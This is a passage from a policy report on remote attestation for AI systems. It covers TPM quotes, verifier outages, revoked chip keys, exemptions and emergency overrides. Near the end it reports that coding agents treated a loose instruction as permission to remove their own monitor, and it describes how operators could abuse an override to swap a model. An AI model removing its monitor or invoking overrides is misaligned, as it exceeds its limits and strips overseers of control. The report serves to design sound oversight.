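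The hospital can also collect evidence for a later check. The TPM can keep signing quotes, but the verifier normally supplies the nonce, so the hospital needs another number it couldn't have predicted. It could use the random values that NIST publishes every minute. A quote containing the value for 2:10 can't be older than 2:10, and if the hospital promptly sends the quote's hash to an outside custodian, the time of receipt shows that the quote wasn't made much later.

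If the hospital's internet connection has failed too, the TPM's counters still help, because each quote includes the number of times the machine has restarted. If the count and the registers are the same at 5 a.m. as at 1:59, the machine hasn't restarted and the TPM has recorded nothing new in those registers.

So the hospital should keep using the model when verdicts stop arriving, provided that the last one was favourable and the machine hasn't restarted. It should stop if a verdict comes back showing the wrong model. Other systems need different rules:

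| System | No verdict arrives | The verdict is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging model | Keep running, label the scans "unverified" and save the quotes | Stop, and let the radiologist set the order |
| Payment agent | Hold large payments unless a person releases them | Stop all payments |
| Water valve | Hand over to a simple local controller or an engineer | Hand over and refuse commands from the AI system |
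| Shopping assistant | Carry on within the spending limit | Ask the customer to confirm each order |

"Fail-closed" is a particularly misleading name for the valve, because blocking the controller could leave the valve open or shut. An open valve could flood a street, and a shut one could cut off the hospital's water, so the utility has to decide beforehand which position is safe.

### A revoked key

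A verifier outage affects the operators that use that verifier, but a compromised key at a chip maker could affect thousands at once. If thieves steal a key that the maker uses to certify its processors, they could make ordinary software pass for a genuine chip, so the maker revokes the key. Once verifiers download the revocation, every machine with a certificate signed by that key fails its next check, including those that nobody has attacked.

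A spare or replacement server with the same kind of chip would probably fail as well, and organisations often buy identical machines. MITRE's draft makes this worse because a failed hardware check ends trust immediately, with no intermediate "alert" state.

Chip flaws have caused mass suspensions before. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards after researchers found a weakness in the keys that the cards' chips generated.

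The EU's age-verification project chose to tolerate more fraud. It doesn't require a way to revoke individual proofs, so if somebody steals an issuer's signing key, forged proofs could circulate for up to three months. In its threat model, the project accepts this risk for a yes-or-no statement about age, but advises anyone protecting higher-stakes decisions to add revocation. The Commission can remove the issuer from its trusted list, but then honest users' proofs from that issuer stop working too.

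How fast to act on a revocation should depend on who could exploit the stolen key. A bank that receives instructions from an unfamiliar company should refuse them at once, because the thieves could be posing as that company's server. The hospital knows which machine is in its own server room, so it could reasonably keep using that machine for a few days while arranging other evidence.

Old records need sorting too. A quote is still good evidence if an outside custodian received its hash before the theft, because the thieves couldn't have forged it by then. Any other quote is doubtful, since the thieves could have forged it after the theft and backdated it.

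Routine key changes can also cause failures. EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Production Hardening* (2026), a guide for organisations that adapt the age-verification app, explains that Android has a new root key for key attestation, and that some phones could be using only the new key by April 2026. A server that trusted only the old root would reject genuine phones, so the guide advises accepting both.

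### Exemptions, delays and overrides

**Exemptions** would spare small operators and people with older phones, but a large company could exploit them by running its agent through a small subsidiary or keeping an old server that can't attest. Dishonest operators would gather in the exempt group, like the bots in Google's holdback. Exemptions should therefore depend on how much harm the system could do, not the size of the firm, and the regulator should inspect exempt operators more often than others. People without an approved phone need another way to get the service, such as calling or visiting in person.

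**Phase-in dates** give operators time to replace equipment on their usual schedule. Google's 2017 rule applied only to new devices, so nobody had to replace a phone, but nine years later the EU's app still has to allow for phones without secure hardware. Mulder notes that trials usually begin in an advisory mode, which records failures without blocking anyone, and later enforce the check on one type of device at a time. The advisory mode would show a regulator how many honest users a rule would exclude. Operators might still buy old machines just before the deadline, or do nothing and lobby to postpone it. A final date for existing equipment would limit the stockpiling.

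**Shared public verifiers** would help operators that can't afford their own, since the verifier and staff made up most of the cost in the hypothetical bank example. The Trusted Computing Group suggests a similar saving for software audits, where a vendor has one trusted audit and all its cloud customers rely on the result.

But whoever runs a public verifier can see who is using which systems and when, and a government could order them to cut off an operator it dislikes. An outage would also affect everyone who relies on the verifier. Several independent verifiers would reduce these risks. Verdicts could also stay valid for a few hours so that a short outage stops nobody, but a hijacked machine could then keep using its last good verdict until it expires.

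**Equivalent software evidence** would let an operator without the chip rely on lighter methods, such as signed logs and receipts from the other party. But vendors will be tempted to call almost anything equivalent. Mulder describes an app that carries its attestation key in its own code, where an attacker can extract the key and use it to sign attestations for a modified app. The regulator should ask which false records a method would detect, and the record should name the method used.

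Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) would let a website accept visitors because a phone company, a paid service or some other trusted organisation has vouched for them. Visitors with nobody to vouch for them could still get in by passing the same tests as today. To protect privacy, the site wouldn't learn who vouched for whom, so it could give newcomers only as much access as its least reliable source would justify. Similarly, an auditor who couldn't tell hardware-backed records from software ones would have to treat them all as software records.

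**An emergency override** would let a named person keep a system running without attestation for a limited time, say four hours. The software would record who authorised it and why, and store that record outside the organisation. A reviewer would later check the saved quotes. *Production Hardening* recommends that signed emergency settings include a timestamp or counter so nobody can reuse an old permission.

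An operator could abuse the emergency override by disconnecting its own verifier, declaring an emergency and swapping the model, so the reviewer should get the outage report from the verifier, not the operator. The AI system must also be unable to invoke the override, since OpenAI's coding agents treated a loosely worded instruction as permission to remove their monitor. Staff may also renew the override every morning because repairing the system is tedious. The regulator has good reason to visit a hospital that uses the override forty times a year when others on the same verifier use it twice.
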